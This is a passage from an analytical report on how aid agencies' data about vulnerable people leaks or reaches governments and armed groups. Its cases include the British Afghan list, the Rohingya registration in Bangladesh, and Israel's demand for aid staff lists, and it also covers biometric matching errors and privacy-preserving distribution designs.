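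In the meantime the government had secretly set up a relocation scheme for those it considered most at risk. By the time of the disclosure, about 4,500 people, most of them relatives of applicants, were in Britain or on their way, at a cost of around 400 million pounds.

Sources disagree about how much harm the leak caused, and nobody has a reliable figure for the deaths. In 2025, a government-commissioned review by Paul Rimmer, a retired intelligence official, concluded that being on the list was unlikely to be the main reason for the Taliban to target someone, partly because they had plenty of other information. In a survey submitted to a parliamentary committee later that year, 49 of about 230 people whose details had leaked said that a relative or colleague had been killed as a result. The survey cannot show how the killers found their victims, and people who had lost someone may have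 been more likely to respond. But Rimmer was judging the Taliban's general behaviour, so his conclusion is weak evidence about any particular killing.

The British government was in a different position from an aid agency. It was subject to national courts and a data protection regulator, and it could offer to resettle people on the list. WFP cannot offer that to anyone in Gaza. On the other hand, an aid agency would find it much harder to stop the press from reporting a leak for almost two years, as the government did.

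### Case files in a chatbot

In 2023 a child-protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences. The state's information commissioner reported in September 2024 that the worker had entered names and other sensitive details about the family. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, therefore received information that the worker's department could not get back.

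The report's odd wording revealed that OpenAI's tool had been used, and the department informed the commissioner in December 2023. There is no indication that anyone outside OpenAI saw the family's details. The more visible harm was in the generated text. The child's father had allegedly used a doll for sexual purposes, but the report presented the doll as evidence that the parents provided suitable toys, which made the danger to the child look smaller. The commissioner concluded that the errors had not changed the outcome for the child.

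This was probably not an isolated incident. The department checked a year of work by the same unit and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 cases. In the second half of 2023, almost 900 employees, about 13% of the workforce, visited the ChatGPT website, though they did not necessarily enter personal data. The commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for two years.

The family were not aid recipients, but aid workers do very similar work when they write up protection interviews. Commercial AI tools are far more common among humanitarians than formal AI policies, so some aid workers have very likely pasted a case file into such a tool. Their organisations would be unlikely to notice, because no one breaks into a system and the original file stays where it was. In Victoria, the practice was discovered only because a report was badly written, so a worker who got a good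 summary might never have been noticed.

Blocking AI tools on office computers prevents their use there, but staff can still photograph a page with their own phones, and the temptation is strong when a caseworker has dozens of reports to write. Staff have less reason to do this if their organisation provides an approved tool under a contract that limits what the supplier may keep.

### How soon should people be told?

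The table shows how long people in the three best-dated break-ins and leaks went without knowing.

| Case | Breach | Organisation noticed | People told |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | 9 November 2021 | 70 days later | Public statement after one more day, individuals over a longer period |
| British list of Afghans | February 2022 | About 18 months later | About 23 months after that |
| WFP in Gaza | 14 May 2026 | A day or two later, according to the whistleblower | About 15 days after that |

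7amleh compares WFP's 17 days with a 72-hour benchmark for reporting breaches. The best-known source of that benchmark is the GDPR, which gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator after it becomes aware of a breach. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for telling the people affected, but requires the organisation to do so "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high. Since the GDPR doesn't bind WFP, a fairer comparison is with the 24 hours that WFP's own contracts give a partner NGO to report a leak. An agency that expects this of a small Chadian NGO could reasonably be expected to warn families in less than two weeks.

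An agency can have good reasons to wait before telling people about a breach. It needs to find out whose records the intruders reached, and it should fix the vulnerability before drawing attention to it. The British ministry had a stronger reason, because it feared that publicity would prompt the Taliban to look for a list they might not yet have. But the secrecy also kept applicants from changing their phone numbers, moving house or warning relatives. The case for waiting was weaker in the Gaza case, because whoever had broken in already knew about the records and only the families were uninformed. Once WFP had shut the application down, it had little to gain by delaying even a short warning.

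A warning is only useful if people can act on it. Martin said it was unclear what families in Gaza were supposed to do with the news "besides freak out". They could ignore suspicious callers, and some could get a new phone number, but few could choose where to sleep. A good message would tell them exactly which details were exposed and how precise the locations were, so that they could judge the danger. The agency can also change its own procedures. For example, if staff accept a name and identity number as proof of who is calling, they should stop as soon as a list of these details leaks.

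### Why it keeps happening

Organisations often know about a weakness but don't fix it in time. The ICRC, for example, had a patch available but didn't apply it soon enough. Goldberg and Loy cite two audits of WFP. The first, in 2017, called for major improvements in how it safeguarded beneficiary data. The second, in 2022, found that its Palestine operation had neither assessed nor reduced the risks of collecting personal data, because it had too few people with the technical skills. These findings were on record four years before the breach, but they do not prove that the same shortcomings let the intruders in.

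Funding cuts make this harder. According to Skau, WFP has cut its workforce from about 24,000 to 18,500 since 2023, after losing 40% of its funding last year. In the same speech, Skau listed wider use of AI and other new technology among WFP's four priorities for 2026. Fewer people will have to patch and monitor the new systems as well as the old ones.

Many organisations also leave more data exposed to a single mistake than the task requires. The British official needed to share about 150 names and sent more than a hundred times as many. WFP's registration application has to be open to the internet so that families can use it, but WFP could move records that staff have verified to a separate system that the application cannot read. An intruder would then find only the newest registrations. The size of the WFP breach suggests that this separation was missing or did not work.

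The ICRC's problem was more difficult because a tracing service has to search data from many national societies together to match someone who reports a missing brother in one country with a man who registers in another. Splitting the database into 60 parts would reduce how much data each theft exposed, but it would also make searching harder. The service could still limit how many records one account can open in a day, since a caseworker rarely needs thousands, though attackers with administrator access might be able to lift the limit.

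Fatafta and colleagues ask for data protection measures that do not halt or delay essential aid. This rules out, for example, keeping a registration system closed until every test is complete while families go hungry. It also makes backups important, such as the existing systems that WFP used to continue food and cash assistance while its application was offline.

The British official and the Victorian caseworker both had permission to see the data and used a convenient tool to do their jobs. Passwords, encryption and a list of authorised users would not have stopped them, because these measures control who can open a file but do little about where its contents go next. This gap also matters when an AI agent works under a staff member's login.

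## How has aid data reached governments and armed groups?

The British official and the Victorian caseworker disclosed data by accident. Data can also get out without hacking when organisations hand it over deliberately, or when someone else takes over the building or state that holds it.

The most common route is joint registration with the host government, which decides who may stay on its territory and keeps its own copy of the data. Whoever controls a territory can demand data as a condition for letting aid workers in. Armed men can seize an aid office and everything in it. In October 2025 the Houthi movement, which controls Yemen's capital, held UN staff in their compound there and took phones, servers and computers. The contents of these devices are not publicly known. A new regime can also inherit the databases of the government it overthrows.

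Recipients often promise to use the data only for a good purpose, but they may later break that promise. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* describes a case from Malaysia, where a minister promised in February 2021 that refugees who came for a Covid-19 vaccine would not face arrest. In late May the government announced that it would arrest people without valid papers in order to vaccinate them. In mid-June UNHCR's office there said it was sharing data on the refugee population, possibly totals rather than names, with the same government for the vaccination campaign. UNHCR had urged the government not to detain refugees, but had not made this a condition of sharing the data.

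### The Rohingya registration in Bangladesh

Since 2016 more than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority to whom Myanmar denies citizenship, have fled to Bangladesh from killings and persecution. In November 2017 the two governments agreed that Bangladesh would send Myanmar lists of refugees and Myanmar would decide who was eligible to return. Bangladesh had already registered the refugees once, but a 2018 evaluation of UNHCR's work noted that the records lacked enough detail about their home villages and families for such lists.

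UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and in June the two began registering refugees together. Staff asked about family, place of origin and relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. UNHCR gave much of this to Bangladesh, including images of thumbprints. Refugees over the age of 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services. UNHCR got Bangladesh to print a commitment on the card that the bearer should not be forced to return.

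Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person. Myanmar reportedly approved about 42,000 of these people for return. UNHCR says it did not help draw up the lists, but confirms that from 2019 the data in them came from the joint registration.

Human Rights Watch investigated what the refugees had known about this. Between September 2020 and March 2021, it interviewed 24 Rohingya about their registration and spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had taken part in or observed the exercise. It sent its questions and findings to UNHCR and published its report in June 2021, after UNHCR had replied.

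All but one of the 24 said that staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned Myanmar. An officer did ask the remaining man for permission, and he agreed because he thought he would lose the card if he refused. Another man looked at his printed receipt while walking back to his tent. Somebody had marked "yes" in the box for whether Myanmar could receive his data, without asking him. The receipt was only in English, which three of the 24 could read.

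Twenty-one of the 24 later learned that Myanmar had approved them for return. All 21 hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would send them back.

### What UNHCR answered, and how strong the evidence is

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. According to its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), staff asked each family separately whether Bangladesh could share its data with Myanmar, counselled people in their own languages, and confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature. UNHCR said families who refused got the same card and help. The refugees told Human Rights Watch they had not signed any form. UNHCR accepted that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

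Most Rohingya have no papers to prove that they come from Myanmar. The exercise was meant to create a record of where they had lived that could one day support their right to go home. Many said they wanted to return if it became safe.

Belkis Wille, who worked on the investigation, acknowledged it was hard to generalise from so few interviews. The sample was also unusual, since Myanmar had approved 21 of the 24 people interviewed but only about 5% of the people on the lists. People who have had to hide may remember a registration interview from two years earlier as worse than it was. The interviews therefore show that the consent procedure failed for some people, but not how often.

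Wille's other argument, which Malay Mail reported, does not depend on the sample. Bangladesh had about 880,000 Rohingya refugees and sent at least 830,000 names, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them agreed. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because some of the names may have come from Bangladesh's earlier registration, which had nothing to do with UNHCR's question, and people who wanted proof that they belonged in Myanmar had a reason to say yes. UNHCR could settle much of this by publishing how many families refused, but it told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority had consented.

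The strongest evidence against UNHCR is what its own staff said at the time. In September 2018 a registration officer told a Rohingya radio programme that the card had no association with repatriation, though the officer mentioned that Bangladesh would share some limited information with Myanmar. In November, after protests in the camps, another official told Reuters that the data collection was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR says Reuters quoted the official selectively, and that the remark meant no actual return would follow from the data. A refugee afraid of being on a list in Myanmar could hardly have been expected to understand it that way.

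UNHCR also did not fully follow its own rules. Its guidelines say it should not share information on individual cases with a refugee's country of origin. Its policy required a data protection impact assessment before an agreement like this one, but staff said they had done several risk assessments and not a "full-fledged" impact assessment. A former senior staff member told Human Rights Watch that UNHCR generally did not conduct impact assessments.

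By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone back, and UNHCR's monitoring had found no harm to refugees or their families from the data sharing. But the military had seized power in Myanmar that February, so the lists were now held by a government the refugees had even more reason to fear. One man said his name was on a Myanmar list of suspected members of a Rohingya armed group, and he thought his approval for return might be a trap.

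The risks in this case seem to have been foreseeable, although *Risks of technology use in humanitarian settings*, a policy brief from the Danish research institute DIIS, presents them as difficult to identify beforehand. Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in the 1970s and 1990s, the 2017 agreement provided for lists, and refugees protested in 2018 because they expected their data to be used this way. UNHCR would have assessed the risks better by asking them.

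### What the Taliban inherited in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of databases that the previous government and its foreign backers had spent years building. Most were military or state systems rather than aid registers.

The Afghan Personnel and Pay System probably held the most revealing data. The United States paid for it to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that the system held about half a million records on soldiers and police, with at least 40 fields for each person. The fields included the names of fathers, uncles and grandfathers, and of the elders who had vouched for a recruit. There was no policy for deleting the data, even if the Taliban took over. A separate biometric database, which the US military helped to set up, covered soldiers, police and suspected criminals.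 The national identity card system also held biometric data, and the intelligence service and the Supreme Court had their own payrolls.

There is some evidence that the Taliban have used these systems against individuals, but not much. Human Rights Watch interviewed 12 people with knowledge of the matter and reported in 2022 that the Taliban might already have used the data in some cases. A former military commander said that they had taken his fingerprints and scanned his irises while he was in detention. Earlier, Afghan media reported that in 2016 Taliban fighters near Kunduz had stopped buses and used a biometric device to look for members of the security forces among the passengers.

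The UN mission in Afghanistan documented at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and members of the security forces between the Taliban takeover and June 2023. As with the leaked British list, nobody can tell how the killers found their victims. Neighbours, informers or paper files in abandoned offices could have identified many of them.

Aid agencies kept their own registers when the Afghan government collapsed in 2021, because they were not part of it. Taliban officials have since demanded lists of beneficiaries and staff, according to OCHA's reports on humanitarian access in Afghanistan.

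### Israel's demand for staff lists

Israel's dispute with aid groups is about data on their employees, not data about aid recipients. It is still the clearest recent case of a government demanding data in exchange for access, and local staff in Gaza face many of the same dangers as the people they help.

An Israeli government resolution of December 2024 required international aid groups that work with Palestinians to register with the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs by the end of 2025 or stop work (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The ministry wanted the names, passport numbers and identification numbers of Palestinian and foreign staff involved in managing or carrying out the work (The National, 2026).

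Israel says it wants to stop Hamas from diverting aid and misusing local employees (Scoop, *Statement Regarding International Aid Organisations Operating In Gaza*). A state at war has a legitimate interest in knowing whether aid staff work for its enemy. Aid agencies dispute that armed groups have diverted much aid (Al-Monitor, 2026), and they fear for their staff. Human Rights Watch found in 2024 that Israeli forces had attacked eight aid-worker locations whose exact coordinates aid organisations had provided. Sharing the coordinates failed to protect people, though the finding does not show that Israel used them to choose targets.

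Officials could also use the lists to look for grounds to reject an aid group. Hasson (2026) reports in *High Court upholds rules requiring Gaza, West Bank aid groups* that the committee that handles registration can reject a group if a staff member has published a call to boycott Israel in the past seven years. AI makes it easy to search thousands of people's posts for such calls.

Israel said soon after the December deadline that about 23 groups had agreed to the rules, according to Arab News' *Israel bars some aid workers from Gaza as groups face suspension*. The Jerusalem Post reported that by March 2026 Israel had approved 30 applications, denied 19 and was still reviewing 47, and that another 34 organisations had not begun the process. Israel notified 37 groups that their registrations had expired, including Oxfam, the Norwegian Refugee Council and the medical aid organisation Médecins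 Sans Frontières (MSF).

As a compromise, MSF offered in January 2026 to give Israel a limited list of staff who had expressly agreed to be named. It wanted assurances that Israel would use the names only for the stated administrative purpose and that MSF would keep control of its staffing and supplies. It did not get them, and on 30 January it announced that it had shared no names and would not share a list. Even with the assurances, the staff's consent would have been questionable, because employees who know that refusing could close the hospital are under heavy pressure to agree.

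European groups also faced a legal problem because, according to Save the Children, the Dutch data protection authority concluded in August 2025 that Israel's requests risked violating the GDPR. Nineteen organisations petitioned Israel's Supreme Court, which froze the ban in February 2026. In April, a director at one of the charities said aid groups were still struggling to work (Dawn, *Israel defying court ruling on Gaza aid access, says NGO*, 2026).

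On 19 May the court rejected the petition. It called the requirement "a limited and proportionate measure" and said that European privacy rules sometimes allow employers to transfer staff data for security reasons. It gave the groups 30 days to hand over the lists or stop work. Hasson reported that most were expected to refuse. In June, 21 states and an EU commissioner urged Israel not to apply the law in its current form (Spanish Foreign Ministry, *Joint statement on humanitarian access in Gaza and the registration law*, 2026).

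Refusing has not ended the groups' work in Gaza. MSF was still operating there in May with local staff and saved medicine, according to Al Arabiya's *Israel says top court upholds aid groups Gaza ban* (2026). But groups without registration cannot bring in supplies or foreign staff, so some have to buy goods inside Gaza at very high prices. Handing over a list does not guarantee approval. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions* describes a 20 July hearing on other petitions, where the state defended its refusal to register Save the Children by citing the charity's public statements and alleged links to a banned organisation. The judges urged the petitioners to withdraw. In late November, al-Rozzi (2026) still questioned in *Israel Continues to Dismantle the Humanitarian System That Keeps Gaza Alive* whether the aid system could keep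 functioning under Israeli restrictions.

### What would have kept the data back

UNHCR's statement on Bangladesh lists measures against accidental loss and against unauthorised access, use and alteration. Even if all of them had worked, they would not have kept any names from Myanmar, because UNHCR had agreed to give Bangladesh the data. Encryption would not have helped, since UNHCR had the key. This suggests that data is safe from its holder's own decisions, and from pressure on the holder, only if the holder never collected it, has deleted it or is technically unable to hand it over. The cases mostly support this, but each of these protections has a drawback or a gap, and another protection, not listed here, also works.

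Not collecting the data is the surest protection, but without a record of their villages, the Rohingya in Bangladesh might find it harder to prove that they have a right to return. UNHCR could have kept the village records in its own files and given Bangladesh only the data an identity card requires. Human Rights Watch recommends a similar approach, a strict firewall between data for services and data for repatriation. A firewall only controls access, however, and an agency that can lift it may come under pressure to do so.

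Deleting data protects people only if it happens before someone else obtains a copy. If UNHCR had deleted its files in 2021, Bangladesh and Myanmar would still have had their copies. In Afghanistan, the payroll database had to exist while soldiers were being paid, but paying them did not require their grandfathers' names. Routinely removing such fields would have been safer than relying on someone to wipe the database during the fall of Kabul.

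Agencies can also build systems that have no list to hand over. For example, a system could confirm that a ration card is valid without revealing who holds it, just as some contact-tracing apps could warn people without a central record of whom they had met. But a government can refuse to let aid in until the agency builds a system that gives it more data.

Agencies can also refuse demands for data. MSF had its employees' names and could have handed them over, but it refused. This protected the data but did serious harm to its work. Refusing is easier for an agency with legal immunity, or with enough money and public support to withstand the consequences, than for a small local NGO whose staff live under the authority making the demand.

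Encryption helps protect data on a seized device if the key is stored elsewhere, but it helps much less if armed men also hold an employee who can log in. In 2022, German security researchers showed that one of the used US military biometric scanners they had bought on eBay contained the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq.

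AI systems create more data for governments to demand. If an agency uses a model to estimate which families are likely to go home, officials can demand the estimates along with the list. They may not even need to demand the list, since a host-government official with a legitimate login to an AI assistant could ask it for everyone from a particular village, and the access controls would allow the request as designed.

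Where a model runs also affects who can access the data. If an agency in Chad sorts complaints on its own server, it doesn't have to share them with a technology company, but soldiers could take the server. If the agency uses a company's data centre abroad, the soldiers can't seize the equipment, but a court in that country may be able to order the company to hand over the data it stores.

AI also makes data more useful to governments that already have it. UNHCR gave Bangladesh thumbprints as images rather than in digital form, which made them harder to search at the time. Software can now turn scanned prints and photographs into searchable records much more easily, and Myanmar could use it on the data it has on at least 830,000 people.

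## What do fingerprint, iris and face registration add, and what do they risk?

UNHCR scanned the fingers and eyes of Rohingya refugees partly so that nobody would register twice or collect another family's rations. Names, birth dates and papers are unreliable for this because clerks transcribe the same name in different ways, people who do not know their date of birth get an approximate one, and many refugees have lost their papers. A fingerprint stays with its owner, so it is useful both to an aid agency and to anyone who gets a copy of the register and wants to find that person.

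### How the matching works

When Mariam enrols, a scanner takes pictures of her irises or fingertips, and software turns each picture into a template. One common type of iris template is a string of 2,048 or 10,240 zeros and ones. For faces, a neural network (a type of machine-learning model) typically produces a list of 512 numbers.

Two scans of the same eye almost never give the same template, because the light, the angle and the dust differ. The software therefore measures how much two templates differ and reports a match if the difference is below a threshold. For irises, it counts the positions at which the two strings differ, leaving out those hidden by eyelashes or glare. The ICRC (2021) points out that templates therefore can't be protected the way passwords usually are. A website stores only a hash of a password, a scrambled version that changes completely if one character changes,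 so two slightly different scans of one eye would produce unrelated hashes.

Agencies use templates for two tasks. Verification compares one person with one record. When Mariam shows her ration card and puts her finger on a reader, the software checks that the print belongs to the cardholder. A one-to-many search, used for deduplication, compares her with everyone in the register. In both tasks the software can make a false match, which treats two people as one, or a false non-match, which treats one person as two. The consequences for a family depend on the task.

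| | Search of the whole register when a family registers | Check of one person when a family collects food |
|---|---|---|
| False match | A family that has never registered looks like a duplicate and may get nothing | Someone with a stolen card collects the family's food |
| False non-match | Someone registers twice and gets two rations | A registered family reaches the front of the queue and cannot collect |

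At registration, a false match can keep a legitimate family out by making a new applicant appear to be already registered, whereas on a phone with face unlock it lets a stranger in. A stricter threshold makes false matches rarer, but the system then misses more people who have registered twice.

### Why large registers produce false matches

Suppose a register holds 1 million people and the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. Checking a new arrival against the register takes a million comparisons and produces about one false match on average. Comparing everyone in the register with everyone else takes about 500 billion comparisons and produces about 500,000 false pairs. If the false match rate is one in a billion, about one search in a thousand produces a false match, and comparing everyone produces about 500 false pairs.

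The number of pairs of people to compare grows with the square of the number of people registered. Colomer, Foloppe and Rodríguez (2024), in *Data Responsibility and Accountability to Affected Populations*, report that the biometric database aid organisations use in South Sudan holds more than six million people. If one comparison in a billion gave a false match, comparing everyone in a register of six million with everyone else would produce about 18,000 false matches, 36 times as many as in a register of one million.

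Real error rates for a single scan are much higher than one in a million. EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) put them at between 0.01% and 5% in *Janus*, a design for safer deduplication that they developed with the ICRC. They calculate the chance that a search wrongly flags a new person as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the register. Even at the lowest of these rates, 0.01%, a new person joining a register of 10,000 would have a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged as already registered.

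Agencies can avoid this by taking several scans and requiring all of them to match. If each of four fingers has a false match rate of 1%, the chance that all four match a stranger's is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. This would wrongly flag about one newcomer in 10,000 in a register of 10,000 people, and one in a hundred in a register of 1 million. Requiring every scan to match also increases false non-matches, since one bad scan is enough to miss a duplicate. If the software fails to recognise each finger 2% of the time, it may miss up to 8% of duplicates. The one-in-100-million figure assumes that errors on different fingers are independent, which is doubtful when all four touch the same dirty scanner.

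How far staff should trust a duplicate flag depends on how common real duplicates are. Suppose 10,000 people register, and the system catches every duplicate but also wrongly flags 1% of people who are not already registered. If 2% of the 10,000 are already registered, the system flags 200 real duplicates and 98 other people, so about one flag in three is wrong. If 15% are already registered, about one flag in nineteen is wrong. Removing flagged records without checking them therefore does the most harm where duplicates are rare.

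### How well it works in dust and bad light

Published accuracy figures often come from clean scanners and cooperative volunteers, but *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues, 2025) used data from real field projects. In Ethiopia, staff had photographed 942 people twice each, mostly outdoors and with cheap smartphones. With a threshold that let through one stranger in 10,000, the software recognised 94.3% of the people it should have. At a distribution for 10,000 families, that would mean about 570 failures on the first attempt. A second photograph would fix some of these.

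Fingerprints did far worse. The sample included only 119 people in Ghana, where dirt and dust often collected on the scanner. When the threshold made both errors equally frequent, each occurred about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers used a freely available model without adapting it to these scans, so the result is weak evidence about the commercial systems that large agencies buy. It is still a good reason to test any system at the site where people will depend on it, so that they don't discover its failures in use, as some refugees in Kakuma did when scanners kept failing to recognise them.

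Error rates also differ between groups of people. Caribou cites rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men, but these widely quoted figures come from a 2018 study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, not software that matches faces. Better evidence comes from the US standards institute NIST, which tested many face matchers in 2019 and found that false matches were often ten to a hundred times as common for some groups as for others. People from East and West Africa had some of the highest rates. A supplier's average error rate could therefore badly understate the errors in a camp in Chad.

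AI may help read prints from worn or dirty fingers. Caribou describes models that sharpen a blurred print by filling in missing ridges, and expects them to reduce both false matches and missed matches. That needs testing, because the models fill the gaps with what they learned from other people's fingers, which could make two strangers' prints look more alike. AI also makes biometrics easier to fake. Software can merge two faces into one picture that matches both people, and in 2018 German activists obtained a genuine passport with such a picture.

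### How much fraud biometrics could catch

The strongest case for biometrics is practical. Staff can search a paper list of a few hundred people, but not one of a hundred thousand. If a refugee loses her card, a scan can show that she is the person who registered in March. It can't show who she was before March or whether she qualifies for aid, but for someone without any papers, it may be the only proof of identity that an official accepts.

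The evidence on fraud is weaker. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) cites estimates that up to 15% of registrations are duplicates, but an agency should not plan on the upper figure. In the largest exercise, in Uganda in 2018, the government and UNHCR checked refugees' biometrics across the country after allegations that officials had inflated refugee numbers. They found about 1.1 million people, roughly three quarters of the number registered. Some of the missing people had probably moved, died or gone home. Fingerprint checks at food distributions in Kenya's refugee camps began in 2013, and two years later a joint inspection by WFP and UNHCR put the savings at more than a million dollars a month. Figures like this count everyone who stops collecting food as a saving, including people the scanner did not recognise.

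Biometrics also catch only certain kinds of theft. They can reveal that a person has registered twice, that a recipient does not exist or that a stranger is using someone's card. They can't prevent missing deliveries, underweight sacks or officials taking a share after the scan. The Engine Room, a non-profit that reviewed the subject for Oxfam in 2018, thought that most fraud happened higher up the supply chain. There seems to be no reliable sector-wide figure for the share of losses that biometrics could prevent, but large scandals support The Engine Room's view. In Yemen in 2018, WFP found that an organisation working with the Houthi authorities had diverted food in the capital. In Ethiopia in 2023, the US government's aid agency suspected federal and regional officials of organising the diversion of food aid.

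Even where recipients cheat, a simpler method may be good enough. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) uses iris scans in refugee camps as a worked example and concludes that a code might be effective enough, with less risk than a new database of features that people can never change. Whether a code is good enough depends on how often codes are lent or stolen, which an agency can estimate by using them in a distribution and checking a sample of recipients.

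### Disputes over who collects the scans

WFP responded to the diversion in Yemen by asking for biometric registration. The Houthi authorities objected to WFP controlling the data, which they said broke Yemeni law, and accused the agency of spying. WFP had announced a partnership with Palantir, a US company that also works for intelligence agencies, four months before it suspended aid. On 20 June 2019 it stopped food aid for 850,000 people in the capital, Sana'a, but continued to feed malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. In August the two sides reached an agreement and distribution resumed, but the Houthis were still delaying registration in early 2020. In December 2023 WFP stopped general food distribution in Houthi-held areas because it lacked money and had not agreed with the authorities on a smaller programme for the neediest.

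*Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) cites the case as an example of how collecting data can draw an aid organisation into a conflict with local authorities. The later seizure of UN equipment in Sana'a suggests that WFP had good reasons to worry about who would control the register. But 850,000 people went without food aid for about two months because of the dispute over the system, which was meant to make sure that the aid reached them.

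In Kenya, accurate fingerprint matching led officials to deny identity cards to Kenyans. During droughts, Kenyan Somalis who lived near the Dadaab refugee camps registered as refugees to get food and medical care. When they or their children later applied for a national identity card, officials found their fingerprints in the refugee database and refused. A lawyer for the petitioners told the court that this had happened to 40,000 people. The Standard reported that 14,762 of them were from Garissa county and 4,952 from Wajir. A government vetting exercise had confirmed years earlier that the petitioners were Kenyan, but they still had no cards. Human Rights Watch (2025) says that such people were in effect stateless, and could not open a bank account or get a driving licence.

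On 21 January 2025 the High Court in Garissa ruled for the petitioners, who had sued the government and also named UNHCR as a respondent. It held that a person who is Kenyan by birth does not lose citizenship by registering as a refugee, according to Kenya Law's summary (2025). The Star (2025) reported that the court gave the government 60 days to remove the victims from the refugee database and to set up a vetting committee, which had to begin work within six months. The victims' prints really were in the refugee database, so a better scanner would not have helped them. Officials were wrong to conclude from this that they were not Kenyan. Before enrolling anyone, an agency that shares a register with a government should agree with it on a quick way to remove people.

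Biometric systems also gain new uses over time, which data protection specialists call function creep. The IOM, the UN's migration agency, proposed biometric registration in South Sudan in 2014 to count people sheltering at a UN base and control movement. Colomer and colleagues, who wrote their study with the IOM, found that several organisations now use it to check who may receive food, health care and money. They recommend that agencies always offer an alternative to people who do not want to give their biometrics.

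In Gaza, the dispute was over screening people who came for food. In May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organisation backed by the US and Israel, opened food distribution sites guarded by American contractors. Israeli plans had included facial recognition at such sites, and the UN refused to take part. The foundation said it would not share recipients' personal data with Israel. In July the Associated Press reported, citing contractors, that some cameras at the sites used facial recognition and that Israeli soldiers and American analysts watched the footage together. The company that ran the sites denied gathering intelligence. The foundation announced in November 2025 that it was closing.

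Unlike registration, facial recognition at a food site can scan people without their consent or cooperation. False matches are also more dangerous, because a person wrongly matched to a watchlist risks arrest or worse, rather than the loss of a ration. If 10,000 people pass a camera in a day and the software compares each face with a watchlist of 10,000 people, a rate of one false match per million comparisons would wrongly identify about 100 people a day.

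In 2015 Oxfam imposed a moratorium on biometrics in its own work so that it could think before collecting any. The Engine Room advised in its review that for most agencies the risks of holding such data outweighed the benefits. In 2021 Oxfam replaced the moratorium with a policy that allows biometrics in a project if their use is justified and the risks have been assessed. The moratorium was probably easier for Oxfam than it would have been for WFP, which feeds far more people and faces more pressure from donors to prove who received the food.

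### Keeping the template on a card

The ICRC (2019) adopted its biometrics policy after 18 months of work. The policy accepts that biometrics can be useful but rules out central databases in the short term, according to an account of its making published by the AI Now Institute (2023). For aid distribution, the fingerprint template is stored on a card that the recipient keeps. At the distribution point, a device compares the person's finger with the card. The ICRC holds no copy, so soldiers who raid its office or governments that demand the fingerprints cannot get them from it. The drawback is that the ICRC has no register to search for duplicates, so someone could register twice and receive two cards, each with a correct template.

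Wang and colleagues worked with the ICRC on a way to distribute aid with such cards while revealing as little as possible. Several members of a household can each have a card, which stores the household's ration and a shared secret key. At each distribution, the card calculates a tag from the key and the round number. A household's cards all produce the same tag in the same round, so staff notice if a second member tries to collect the same ration. The tags change each round, so nobody can use them to follow a household over time.

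Donors also want proof that the food went to registered families, so the card signs a sealed record of the ration, called a commitment. It has the form g^m × h^r, where m is the number of sacks, r is a random number that hides m, and g and h are fixed public values. If an auditor multiplies all the commitments, the exponents add, and the result is a commitment to the total number of sacks. The auditor can compare that total with the warehouse records without learning what any family received.

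A prototype on an ordinary smart card took less than five seconds per collection, even with a list of 512 cancelled cards to check. The design still depends on honest staff at registration, who see the family's details and could enrol people who do not exist. Distribution sites also have to exchange their lists of tags, if necessary on a USB stick, or a household could collect at two of them. If the card does not check a fingerprint, someone else can use it, and the design cannot stop armed men from forcing a family to hand over its food afterwards. In 2024, Biometric Update still described the design as a proposal.

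*A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea so that families can spend a budget in several shops. The cards read and update balances in an encrypted database without revealing whose balance it is. A bank could offer a shared account much more easily, but banks have to check their customers against government lists and report any matches.

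### Looking for duplicates without a readable register

Janus is an attempt to restore the search that the ICRC gave up. It splits the work between a registration station in the field and an office somewhere safer, such as the ICRC's headquarters, and neither can read the stored templates alone. When a new person arrives, the station takes a scan, and the two sites jointly calculate whether it matches any stored template. The station receives only a yes or no, and deletes the scan. If an armed group takes over the station, the other office stops cooperating and the search no longer works.

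EdalatNejad and colleagues built three versions and measured them on a laptop.

| Version | How it protects the templates | Cost of checking one newcomer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split data | Each office holds half of every template, and one half reveals nothing | 1,000 people, two irises: 39 seconds and 0.93 GiB of data traffic | Too slow for larger programmes |
| Encryption | The station compares encrypted templates, and the other office holds the key | 8,000 people: 40 seconds and 56 MiB with two irises, 4.4 seconds and 155 MiB with four fingers | Needs a good connection |
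| Protected hardware | The templates stay in a sealed part of one computer's processor | 8,000 people: under 50 milliseconds and less than 1 KiB | Researchers have extracted secrets from such processors |

The Janus paper recommends the encrypted version for larger projects because it completes a registration in under a minute, but the times in the table cover only the calculation. On a connection of 1 megabit per second, which would be good in many camps, 56 MiB takes about eight minutes to transfer and 155 MiB about 22. The ICRC's typical programmes have up to 10,000 recipients, and Janus suits that size. For a register of 1 million, each four-finger search would take about nine minutes of computing and 20 gigabytes of traffic if both grow in proportion to the register. A faster computer could reduce the computing time, but the data would take just as long to transfer.

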